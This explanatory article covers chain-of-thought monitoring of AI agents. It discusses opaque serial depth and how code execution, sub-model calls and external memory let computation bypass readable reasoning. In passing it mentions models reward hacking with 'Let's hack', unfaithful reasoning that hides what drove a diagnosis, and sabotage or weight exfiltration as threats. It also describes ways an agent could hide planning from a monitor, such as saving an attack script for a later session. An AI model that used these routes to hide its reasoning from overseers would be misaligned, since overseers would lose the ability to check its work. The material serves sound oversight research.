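# Offloading agent computation to code, tools and external memory: what stays readable

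## The argument that hard thinking must appear in text, and what agents add

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or a second AI system oversees a language model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. The method rests partly on the argument that today's language models cannot carry out a long sequence of dependent steps internally, so on hard tasks they have to write some of the steps down, mostly in ordinary language. Developers also run these models as agents, inside software that lets them execute programs, send work to other models and keep files between sessions. An agent can therefore do work and store results outside its written reasoning, and an overseer who reads only the reasoning may miss them.

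### Tokens, forward passes and written reasoning

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. Each run of this computation is called a forward pass. Software picks a token from the result, adds it to the end of the input and starts another forward pass, repeating until the text is complete.

Nearly all leading models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. Information moves up the stack and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but never directly from a higher layer down to a lower one. The number of layers is fixed, so a single forward pass allows only a limited number of sequential steps, however much the model computes in parallel at each one. A result from a high layer can return to the bottom only if the model emits a token that carries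 it and reads that token on the next pass. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, the AI safety researcher Tomek Korbak illustrates this with a diagram in which every path from an upper layer to a lower one runs through tokens that people can see.

A school buys 23 boxes of 17 pencils, gives away 46 pencils and shares the rest equally among 15 classes. It buys 23 × 17 = 391 pencils and has 391 − 46 = 345 left to share, so each class gets 345 ÷ 15 = 23. Parts of the multiplication can be done at the same time, since 20 × 17 and 3 × 17 do not depend on each other. But the subtraction needs the product, and the division needs the result of the subtraction. Serial computation is computation in which each step needs the result of the one before. When a model writes "23 × 17 = 391", later forward passes can use the 391. A model's chain of thought is text of this kind, which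 it writes before it acts or answers and reads back as it continues.

The pencil sum only illustrates the mechanism, because current models can do a good deal more than three steps without writing anything. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested how far models get on competition mathematics with no written reasoning. It measured a "time horizon", which is roughly the time people need for problems that the model solves half the time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's was 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its score. Even so, the point at which a model has to start writing moved a long way between the two models.

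### The argument in four premises

The best-known statement of the argument comes from Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. The most severe harms that an AI system could cause require long reasoning.
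2. Long reasoning requires working memory, a store of intermediate results on which later steps can draw.
3. In a transformer, the working memory for any sufficiently long series of steps is the chain of thought.
4. People can, by default, understand the chain of thought.

If all four premises hold, someone who reads the chain of thought of a system intent on serious harm will see at least some of the reasoning behind that harm. Premises 3 and 4 together form the technical claim that sufficiently long serial reasoning must pass through the chain of thought, where people can by default understand it. This section calls that claim the "readable-thinking argument".

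The premises have different kinds of support. The one about severe harms is a judgement about the world. Korbak and colleagues mean acts that require planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as sabotage, or a model copying its own weights out of the company's computers. They think many of the worst risks are probably like this, but they leave the question open. They expect more exceptions as people give AI systems more high-stakes work, where a single careless or hostile action might cause severe harm. In 2025 they wrote that the systems of the time were unlikely to manage a sophisticated cyberattack. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) places Astra at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, so the premise now bears on models in use.

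The premise about working memory is the firmest of the four because it follows from the transformer's architecture. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) restates it in terms of complexity theory, where the depth of a circuit measures how many steps must happen one after another. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve certain problems that are easy for a computer working step by step, including a standard form of planning. A transformer without a chain of thought should therefore struggle to do much planning, however large it is. This depends on the architecture, though, since a network that feeds its internal states back into itself would not need the text.

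People can read a model's chain of thought because of how the model was trained. Models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and afterwards use words much as people do. The transformer's design doesn't require this, so a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings. Korbak and colleagues worry that heavy training on results alone might pull the text away from plain language. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) lists this kind of encoded reasoning, along with models that write no chain of thought, as the two main ways monitoring could fail. Otherwise, it requires only that an observer can tell what the model used the text to think about, even if the text isn't a complete and accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

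### Needing to write and tending to write

Models often write out reasoning they don't need to complete a task. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish the necessity to think out loud, where the model would fail the task without a chain of thought, from the propensity to do so, where it could succeed without one but writes it anyway. Both are useful to an overseer. Models caught cheating on tests have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and a monitor can detect this whether or not the model needed to write it.

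A model that tends to reason in text but doesn't need to may stop if it learns that someone is reading, or if training rewards it for brevity. The need is more durable, at least until the model becomes able to do the task without writing out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues admit that they cannot tell how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from the tendency and how much from the need. They add that when a task does not require a chain of thought, harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety, because the bad reasoning may have taken place inside the network. Astra does seem to need to reason in text. When OpenAI's testers asked it to solve long mathematics problems in secret during a coding job, a monitor with access to the whole record noticed every time.

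Even if a model must write out some of its reasoning to complete a hard task, the text may not include the part that would reveal misbehavior, as Korbak and colleagues also point out. The model might write out the laborious but harmless part and work out the incriminating part within a forward pass or two.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found something like this. They gave language models patient records and asked them to choose a diagnosis from ten thyroid conditions. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a one per cent chance of answering correctly without written reasoning, so the chain of thought could not just be a justification for an answer the model already had. Then they deleted one fact from the record, such as the patient's sex, sampled about a thousand chains of thought with the fact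 and a thousand without it, and compared how often the model was right.

The comparison gives a lower bound on the fact's influence. If a model answers correctly at rate *p*₁ with the fact present and *p*₀ without it, at least (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁ of its correct answers with the fact present depend on that fact. For example, if a model were right 50 per cent of the time with the patient's sex in the record and 40 per cent without it, at least a fifth of its correct answers with sex included would depend on it. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the measured bounds were 19 per cent for sex and 24 per cent for a field labelled "query on thyroxine". The chains of thought almost never gave either as a reason.

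Bürger and colleagues tested whether a fact such as the patient's sex could change the final answer in one unwritten step, without affecting the reasoning before it. They took reasoning that the model had written without the fact, stopped it at the point where the answer had settled, and then added the fact. This produced about 7 per cent of the full effect for sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine field. These small effects suggest that most of the influence worked through the written reasoning, even though the model almost never mentioned that influence there. How it did so is still an open question.

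The tasks were harmless and the models had at most 31 billion parameters, so the result doesn't establish a general failure rate. It does limit what an overseer can expect to find in the text just because a task is hard. Bürger and colleagues suspect that the text becomes dependable when the thing the overseer is looking for, and not just the task around it, takes many forward passes in a row. An elaborate plan to deceive would probably meet that condition, but a bias or a motive that slightly tilts each choice might not.

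### The agent loop and its three extra routes

Everything so far concerns a model that reads a question, writes and answers. An agent repeats that cycle, taking actions in between. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A program around the model, often called a harness, assembles the input from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model then writes some reasoning and produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is text requesting an action from the surrounding software. The harness carries out any tool call, adds the result to the end of the input and runs the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message to the user instead of a tool call.

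In Bolin's example, a user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model reasons briefly and requests a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command and returns the file's contents as input for the next round. One request can involve hundreds of such rounds. The main product is often an artifact rather than the closing message. An artifact here is anything an agent leaves outside its reasoning text, such as code, files, notes or database entries.

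The loop opens three routes by which work can leave the chain of thought, and the pencil sum can go down any of them.

An agent can write one line of code to compute (23 × 17 − 46) ÷ 15 and get back the number 23. The intermediate values, 391 and 345, exist briefly in the computer's memory but never appear in the agent's reasoning. They are lost unless someone has arranged to save the program's execution trace, which is a list of the values it passes through as it runs. This example has three steps, but a program could run three billion in the same way. This bears directly on premise 3, because the chain of thought is no longer the only working memory available for serial computation. Formal measures of hidden reasoning don't account for this computation. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) treats a computer that a model reaches through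 tool calls as outside the AI system, just like a person the model exchanges messages with.

The agent can also hand the problem to another model, either directly or through a program it wrote. This sub-model call may go to a second copy of the same model or to a different model. The second model works through the sum in its own chain of thought and returns "23". Premise 3 still holds for each model individually, since each has to write down its own long reasoning. The problem is with premise 4, because text that is readable by default helps little if nobody collected the transcript containing it. A person following the first agent sees only the question it sent and the number it received.

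Finally, the agent can save "345 pencils left" to a file and finish the job in a later session. Information that an agent stores outside its current input and reads back later is called external memory. It serves as working memory that premise 3 doesn't cover, and it can outlast the chain of thought that produced it. If the memory is text, anyone who opens the file can read it, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat readable memory as adding nothing to a model's capacity for hidden reasoning. But some systems could store activations (the numbers inside the network), learned vectors or changed weights instead of words. A model could read this opaque memory, process it further without producing text, and store the result, any number of times. There would then be no limit on hidden reasoning, and premise 4 would fail. The same is true of models that send each other internal states instead of written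 messages.

None of these routes undermines the claim that long reasoning needs working memory, but they limit what follows from the premise that severe harms require long reasoning. An agent might work out an attack over many pages in one session and save it as a script, which a later session could run with hardly any reasoning. The harm still required long reasoning, but someone who reads only the later session's chain of thought won't see it.

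### Leaving the text, and leaving the reader behind

Moving computation out of the chain of thought doesn't always weaken oversight. With the pencil program, neither intermediate result appears in the reasoning, but the reader has the formula, can run it again, and knows what it was for. The reader is arguably better off, since a program does exactly what its code specifies and written arithmetic may contain slips. In the thyroid experiment, by contrast, the influence seems to have run largely through the text, yet the reader still missed it.

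Whether computation leaves the reasoning text is therefore a separate question from whether readers lose the information they need for oversight. Overseers mainly need to know the agent's plan and purpose: what it is trying to do, how, and why it chose that approach. Monitorability usually means how well an observer can tell from the available record whether an agent has some property of interest, such as cheating. An agent can move almost all of its arithmetic into programs without becoming less monitorable, and it can become much less monitorable even if all of its arithmetic stays in the text.

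A record can also be readable without explaining the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that an interpretable intermediate state is a snapshot of part of a computation, which can fall far short of explaining the method. Chains of thought often explain more, because models imitate the way people set out their reasons. A running program that outputs a column of correct values isn't imitating human explanation. The line "345", for example, is legible but doesn't show that the number refers to pencils, or that the school had a reason for giving 46 of them away.

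The distinction matters to anyone who wants to supervise reasoning steps as well as results. One reason to supervise steps is that some results are hard to judge. A research plan or a large piece of software may look fine for months. Korbak and colleagues think that grading the steps could help with such tasks and might lead models to reason in safer ways, though it may also make the written steps a less faithful guide to how the model decides. For an agent, the supervisor has to decide what counts as a step. It might be a sentence of reasoning, a command, a thousand operations inside a program, or an answer from another model. If the plan is written out and the program only carries it out, the supervisor can assess the plan and test the program separately. But if the program also makes the choices, a supervisor who approves the sentence "I will run the script" has assessed very little of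 the reasoning.

OpenAI's policy has been to reward models for outcomes and leave the chain of thought ungraded, so that training gives them no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, reports in the essay *An Alien Mind* that this policy is becoming harder to maintain because the models' reasoning is increasingly mixed with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes the boundary between graded and ungraded text less clear.

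## How much computation can happen between readable steps

The premise about working memory depends on a limit on how many steps a transformer can take in a row before it has to produce a token. Computer scientists have proved theorems about this limit for idealised networks, and two research groups have recently quantified it for particular models. Their numbers depend on conventions, the most important of which for agents is whether the computer that runs the agent's programs counts as part of the system.

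### What written steps add

Complexity theorists study such limits with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates (AND, OR, NOT). A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied what a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per stored number can compute as its input gets longer. Without a chain of thought, it can solve only problems that circuits of constant depth and reasonable size can solve. Such circuits cannot tell whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. With *T* written steps, the transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can solve. Such a circuit can easily solve the odd-or-even problem, so the chain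 of thought makes the transformer strictly more powerful.

The proof constructs a transformer that evaluates the circuit one gate per token. On each forward pass, it looks up the values that feed the next gate, computes that gate's value and writes it as a token. The bottom layer can use this value on the next pass, so the count of steps starts again from zero. In an earlier experiment, a model that wrote a row of dots before answering did no better than one that answered at once. Li and colleagues explain that the model ran a forward pass for each dot, but the dot carried no result to the next pass.

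If the number of tokens a transformer writes grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, it gains no power beyond that of constant-depth circuits, because there are few enough possible texts for a parallel circuit to try them all at once. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly concludes that a logarithmic chain adds little, while a chain that grows in proportion to the input adds real power on sequential problems.

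The theorem allows a different network for every input length, whereas a real model uses one network for all of them. If the network may store its numbers more precisely as inputs get longer, the claim of strictly greater power depends on a standard but unproven conjecture about circuits. The theorem also concerns what some setting of the weights could compute, and training may not find that setting. Li and colleagues therefore also trained small transformers on several tasks. In one, the network had to work out the combined effect of many successive reorderings of five objects. Without written steps, it was right about 20 per cent of the time, no better than guessing among five options. When the researchers trained it to write out the intermediate arrangements, it did well.

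The chain of thought in the proof is a string of gate values, each zero or one. The theorem therefore supports premise 3, that long reasoning needs the text as working memory, but not premise 4, that people can understand the text.

It also leaves open how much a real model can do before it has to write, since a network of fixed depth can do only a limited number of steps in sequence. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) studies transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so each doubling of the input adds only a fixed amount of depth. These transformers can solve every problem in the class that includes the five-object task, and can tell whether two points in a graph are connected. Under standard conjectures, transformers of fixed depth cannot do either. A modest number of extra layers can therefore let a model handle much longer inputs without writing out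 intermediate steps.

### A model with a memory it can read and write

External memory also lets a language model work on problems whose intermediate results would not all fit in the text it can read at once. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) shows that Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, connected to a memory outside the model, can simulate a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine reads and writes one symbol at a time on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other, so it can carry out any algorithm.

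The memory in this construction is a dictionary of names and values. In each cycle, a small program fetches the next prompt from memory, fills in the stored values and sends it to the model. The program then searches the model's answer for assignments, such as a new symbol for the current place on the tape, stores them and starts the next cycle. Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each of the machine's 15 states and did not retrain the model. Because the machine uses only two symbols and one state ignores the symbol, only 29 cases can arise. Schuurmans ran the model on every one and checked its answer.

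The result assumes that the memory is unlimited and that the model always picks its most likely next token, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. It was also fragile, since not every model Schuurmans tried worked, and Flan-U-PaLM couldn't reliably follow "if, then, else" instructions, so the prompts use only "if, then". A follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), proves that a language model with an unlimited chain of thought can also simulate a universal Turing machine without external memory. In principle, then, a file the model reads back is as good a working memory as its own reasoning.

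Schuurmans's machine can run indefinitely, but everything one call of the model passes to the next is text. The readable-thinking argument therefore requires a limit only on how much a system can compute without leaving anything to read, not on how much it can compute in total.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed measuring that second quantity by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation without a human-interpretable intermediate step. They define it in two stages.

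The first gives the depth of a single network. They break the network's calculation down into a circuit whose gates do something simple to one or two numbers, such as adding them or taking the larger. Many different circuits compute the same function, and the shallowest one sets the depth:

depth of a network = the smallest value, over all circuits of reasonable size that compute the same function, of the length of the circuit's longest path

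"Reasonable size" means polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. Without this condition, a lookup table with an entry for every possible input could count as a shallow circuit.

The second stage joins all the forward passes in a run into one large circuit and marks the nodes that people can interpret, which for an ordinary language model are the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any stretch between marked nodes. In a transformer that writes ordinary text, the deepest such stretch is one forward pass.

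Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the counting with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden layer feeds into a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies the ReLU (1 step), which makes 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (1), adds the four products (2) and applies the ReLU (1), which makes 4.
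- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds the products (2), which makes 3.

The total is 9. Adding four numbers takes two steps because a circuit can add them in pairs and then add the two sums. Adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up. These sums account for much of the depth of a large model.

For Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the four Google models studied, the same procedure gives a depth of 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* steps, where *T* is the number of tokens in the input. At the maximum input of about 32,000 tokens, the depth is 4,490 steps. For Gemma 3 27B, the figure is 11,662. The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters but only 2.6 times the depth, since developers put much of the extra size into wider layers. Doubling the input length adds only 8 steps to the smaller model's depth.

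These figures are upper bounds. Nobody can search through all possible circuits for the shallowest, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues write down one circuit that works and measure its depth. They also released a program that automates the count in seconds and overestimates their hand counts by about 28 per cent. With the program, they estimated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, against 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token. Part of the difference is due to the number of layers, which is 28 in the mixture-of-experts model and 48 in Gemma.

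Opaque serial depth varies much more between architectures than between model sizes. For an ordinary transformer, it grows in proportion to *L*(log *T* + log *D*), where *L* is the number of layers and *D* is the width, the number of values representing each token inside the network. In latent reasoning, a model feeds its internal state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. If people cannot interpret those states, the depth is that of one forward pass multiplied by the number of latent steps. A thousand latent steps would increase Gemma 3 1B's depth from 4,490 to about 4.5 million. Recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from token to token, fall between these two cases, with depth growing in proportion to (*L* + *T*) log *D*. For models with opaque memory, the measure has no upper limit.

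### Redwood's rule for what is readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide which nodes are interpretable. They suggest either testing whether an observer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the node alone, or looking at what training pushed the node to produce. Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turn the second approach into a fixed rule. They call a node natural-language-rooted if it meets three conditions.

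- The model started from pretraining on material that people understand, and the node began by producing material of that kind. Code, data files and images count as well as prose.
- The node can still output only tokens whose meaning comes from that pretraining, apart from a few markers with a meaning of their own, such as one for the end of a text.
- The developers have not altered the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.

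Latent reasoning and chains of thought in invented symbols fail the second condition. Text that developers have trained to encode a network's activations fails the third, even if it reads like English. Sheffield and colleagues also rule out training that passes error signals back through a node as if it were a continuous quantity, because the small adjustments could give the node's contents a meaning no person would recognise.

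A developer can work all this out before training begins, from the design and the training plan, but the measure therefore ignores what training does to the text. If reinforcement learning turned a model's reasoning into gibberish, the model's depth would stay the same. Sheffield and colleagues accept this deliberately, because legibility is harder to define and a rule requiring it would encourage developers to train the reasoning to look like clean English, which could make it a less accurate account of how the model decides. That choice seems reasonable, but it means that a low depth is no evidence that anyone can follow the reasoning.

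They also give a rule of thumb for ordinary transformers, where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the width and *S* the length of the input, with each logarithm rounded up:

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

The four log₂ *d* terms come from sums across the width of the network, and the log₂ *S* term from a sum over the tokens in the input. The 17 covers the rest of a layer's computation. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a maximum input of 32,768 tokens. The logarithms are 11 and 15, so the depth is about 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Sheffield and colleagues counted more carefully, layer by layer, and got 1,954. The figures differ slightly because the rule of thumb assumes typical proportions and assumes that every layer attends to the whole input, while 22 of Gemma's 26 layers attend only to the latest 512 tokens.

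The larger difference, between 1,954 and 4,490, comes from the gates, not from what counts as readable. Both groups treat tokens as readable, so both measure one forward pass of the same model.

| Part of Gemma 3 1B | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 22 layers that see 512 tokens | 169 | 73 |
| Each of the 4 layers that see the whole input | 181 | 79 |
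| Input and output stages together | 48 | 32 |
| Whole model | 4,490 | 1,954 |

Sheffield and colleagues let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can multiply two numbers by fixed weights, add the products and apply a ReLU, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues count as three steps. Gemma's activations are 16-bit numbers, so two fit into one 32-bit value, which removes a round of addition from many of the sums. The biggest reduction is in normalisation, a rescaling that happens four times in each layer. It takes 17 steps each time, or 68 of the 169 steps in the first row of the table. Sheffield and colleagues run half of these rescalings alongside other work and do the rest in about three steps each.

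A depth figure means little without its counting rules, and it can mislead even under one set of rules. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, looks unusually deep because each of its 61 layers runs a 100-step iterative normalisation twice, which adds 12,200 to its depth. Each normalisation takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues regard the high figure as a flaw in their definition of depth, because such a small calculation could not hide dangerous reasoning.

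### Astra and the size of the limit

Because of such differences, Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret designs should report depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth, with both counted the same way. OpenAI gave one figure of roughly this kind after the press reported in September 2026 that its model Astra was a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times before producing each token. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, found that several safety researchers worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about a precedent that other companies would take further. Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

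Depth is a better basis for judging Astra than the word "looped". A 60-layer network that runs twice has about the same depth as a 120-layer network that runs once. But GPT-4's depth isn't public, and GPT-4 may be the wrong comparison. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. That is a big jump by the standards of ordinary transformers. In open-weight models, depth has grown with roughly the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If that continues while training budgets grow fivefold each year, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to rise by about 22 per cent a year, doubling every three or four years.

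The blog post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes another objection to Pachocki's statement, from Ryan Greenblatt, one of their co-authors. OpenAI may have set the number of loops low for now and could increase it with little effort. The factor of two would then describe the current setting rather than what the design allows.

Researchers also disagree about how low the depth has to be. The same post cites the safety researcher Fabien Roger, who would still say that an AI relies mainly on text if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through text. Roger counts about 400 operations in a forward pass of GPT-3, so GPT-3 could loop 250 times before exceeding that threshold. Redwood's rule of thumb gives GPT-3 a depth of 96 × (56 + 11 + 17) = 8,064, based on its 96 layers, width of 12,288 and input of 2,048 tokens, so it would reach the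 threshold after about 12 loops. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, thinks such thresholds are far too generous. The complexity theorists he consulted agreed that a depth limit has to be very low before it rules out much.

Some evidence supports Irving. According to the post, tests on open-weight models suggest that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double its time horizon without written reasoning, although those tests had several confounders. Astra's horizon of 30.9 minutes is about three doublings above its predecessor's 3.6, which would take a little over twice as many layers. That is close to what Sheffield and colleagues guessed, but the fit is loose and may be a coincidence, since loops probably help less than separate layers do. Depth is also not the only cause. It limits the number of unwritten steps, but a better-trained model can get more out of the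 same number. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) reports that models which are better at predicting text after pretraining also reason better without writing.

### Where the model ends and the computer begins

All these figures describe a model that reads and writes text. For an agent, the count also depends on what is considered part of the system. Sheffield and colleagues treat an agent and its memories as one AI system, and do the same for a swarm of agents that send each other messages. Text memories and messages add no depth because they consist of readable tokens. The computer that runs the tool calls counts as outside the system.

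Suppose an agent as deep as Gemma 3 1B reasons for a few hundred tokens and then writes a short program that squares a large number, keeps the remainder after dividing by another large number, and repeats this on the remainder a million times. The computer returns the last remainder, and the agent writes a one-line answer. Each step needs the previous result, and there is no known shortcut if nobody knows the factors of the divisor. This matters because depth refers to the shallowest circuit that does the job. A program that added a million numbers one at a time would also take a million steps, but a circuit could add them in 20.

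If the computer is treated as outside the system, the program's text is an output and the number the program returns is a new input. The longest opaque path is still one forward pass, so the depth of the run is 1,954, whether the program takes ten steps or a billion. The depth would be the same if the agent had written out all million results in its chain of thought, where a reader could have checked them.

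When the computer is counted as part of the system, at least a million steps lie between the program's text and the returned number. The returned number doesn't count as a readable node under Redwood's rule, because it didn't come from a model that learned from human language. The path therefore continues through the next forward pass, which brings the depth to at least 1,001,954, more than 500 times the first figure.

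Keeping a log would lower the second count. If the program prints its current value after every step, and the overseer accepts these values as interpretable, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition allows, then the program does only one squaring and one division between readable values. For numbers of a few hundred digits, that computation is much shallower than a forward pass, so the depth of the whole run drops back to 1,954.

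There are good reasons to leave the computer out of Redwood's measure. The measure is meant to describe a design before training, when nobody knows which programs the model will write. If it counted the computer, every model with access to one would have practically unlimited depth, and a switch to latent reasoning would barely change the measured depth. A million squarings, like the normalisation in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also form a long chain with no room for a plan.

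Someone reading a program can also see the algorithm, which readable intermediate states may not reveal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a text diffusion model, which drafts a whole passage and then revises it repeatedly. If one draft contains "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7", a reader can see that the model changed its guess but not why. A program's code doesn't show the intermediate states, but a reader who wants them can usually run it again.

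Some programs, however, can work out a plan. Choosing a series of actions with uncertain outcomes is thought to be beyond shallow circuits, but a textbook algorithm can do it in a few dozen lines of code. A model that can run code can therefore get such a plan without writing out the reasoning behind it, however shallow its forward pass is. The readable-thinking argument depends on a limit on everything an agent can work out between readable steps, so that limit has to include what the agent computes by running code.

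Schuurmans's construction suggests a more principled way to decide what counts as part of the system. Schuurmans limited the software around the language model to very simple operations, such as matching patterns, copying text and updating counters, to ensure that the computing power came from the model. Such software stores results but does hardly any of the reasoning. A Python interpreter, by contrast, can carry out any algorithm without a language model. By that standard, text files and messages add no depth, as in Redwood's accounting, but a tool that runs arbitrary code counts as part of the system.

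Whether to count the computer as part of the system should probably depend on the purpose. It should be left out when comparing Astra with GPT-4, or when deciding whether to build a latent-reasoning model at all. It should be counted when judging what an agent could have worked out unseen in a particular run, and the depth then depends mostly on how often the program recorded its values.

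## Running programs in place of written reasoning

Researchers first connected language models to program interpreters, which run code, because the models often set up calculations correctly but made arithmetic mistakes. Agents now also write programs that call other tools, filter the results and pass only a small part to the model. How much an overseer loses depends more on what kinds of steps leave the chain of thought than on how many do.

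### From word problems to agents

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) gave a model a few worked examples with the reasoning written as a short program. Where a model would normally write that two cans of three tennis balls make six balls, the example had the line `bought_balls = 2 * 3`. The examples stopped before the answer, so the model did too, and a Python interpreter ran its program to get the result. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, OpenAI's Codex model solved 72.0 per cent this way and 65.6 per cent with an ordinary chain of thought.

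The gain came mainly from the interpreter. When Codex had to write the program and work out the result itself, it solved only 23.2 per cent of the problems. Gao and colleagues then made the problems harder by replacing one number in each with a random integer of up to seven digits. The score with a chain of thought fell to 23.1 per cent, while the score with programs fell only to 61.2 per cent. In 16 of the 25 problems they compared across both versions, the model wrote almost the same reasoning each time but could not do the arithmetic with the larger numbers.

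Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, tested much the same method on eight sets of mathematical and financial questions and gained about 12 per cent on average over a chain of thought. They stressed that models have trouble with repetition as well as large numbers. If a model gets each addition right 90 per cent of the time, its chance of getting 50 in a row right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one per cent, whereas a program can repeat an addition 50 times in a few lines. Without worked examples, the model tended to reason in comments, the notes in a program that the interpreter skips. An overseer might have wanted to keep this habit, but Chen and colleagues made the model less likely to produce the "#" sign that opens a comment, and its answers improved greatly.

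*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from calculations to actions. Agents then usually requested one tool at a time, in plain text or a fixed data format. With the paper's method, CodeAct, the agent writes Python that can call several tools, store their results in variables and repeat an action for every item in a list. On 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, a version of GPT-4 succeeded 74.4 per cent of the time with code and 53.7 per cent with text. It also needed fewer rounds of the agent loop, an average of 5.5 instead of 7.7. In each round the model reads a result and may write something about it, so with fewer rounds an overseer has fewer chances to see how the model interpreted its results.

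As models got better at arithmetic, they had less need to use code for it. Chen and colleagues' method raised Codex's score on GSM8K by 8.5 points but GPT-4's by only 5.2, from 92.0 to 97.2 per cent. Today's agents also use code because of the amount of data they handle.

### Scripts that call the tools

An agent that calls its tools directly has to read everything they return. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, from November 2025, describes how many tokens this can use. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting agents to outside systems such as document stores and customer databases. If an agent copies the transcript of a two-hour meeting from one system to another, the whole text passes through the model twice, which can add 50,000 tokens. An agent that writes code can transfer the transcript without passing it through the model. It can also look up only the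 tool descriptions it needs, which in one of Anthropic's examples cut the tokens from 150,000 to 2,000. In another example, the agent fetches a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows and reads only five of them.

In *Code execution with MCP*, a blog post about Anthropic's article, Willison (2025) reports that he had already stopped using MCP with coding agents because command-line programs and ordinary code libraries worked better.

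Later that month, Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* announced a built-in version called programmatic tool calling. A developer marks which tools a script may call, and the model writes a Python script that calls them. The script runs in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer, and pauses whenever it needs a tool until the developer's software supplies the result. The model reads only what the script prints at the end.

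Anthropic gives the example of finding out which members of a 20-person team overspent their travel budget in one quarter. An agent calling the tools directly would fetch 20 lists of expenses, more than 2,000 lines in all, and add them up itself. With programmatic tool calling, a script adds them up, and the model receives the names and totals of the two or three people who overspent. On complex research tasks, this method reduced average token use by 37 per cent, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on an internal test of knowledge retrieval rose from 25.6 to 28.5 per cent.

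By early 2026, Anthropic's models were treating web pages the same way. According to the developer guide *Advanced tool use*, newer versions of the company's search tools have the model write code to filter the results before it reads them. This raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding specific information online, from 45.3 to 61.6 per cent, and cut input tokens by an average of 24 per cent across tests. Given these gains, developers are unlikely to go back to having the model read everything.

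The developer can still see the expenses, because their own software supplied them. Each tool request carries a label identifying the script that made it, so a company could store all 2,000 lines next to the code that used them. But the record no longer contains any of the model's comments on the data. If an employee had claimed the same flight twice, a model reading the list might have noticed and written about it, but the script just adds the fare twice. Anthropic recommends the method when the intermediate data should not influence the model's reasoning, and advises using it less when the model should see and think about all of the data.

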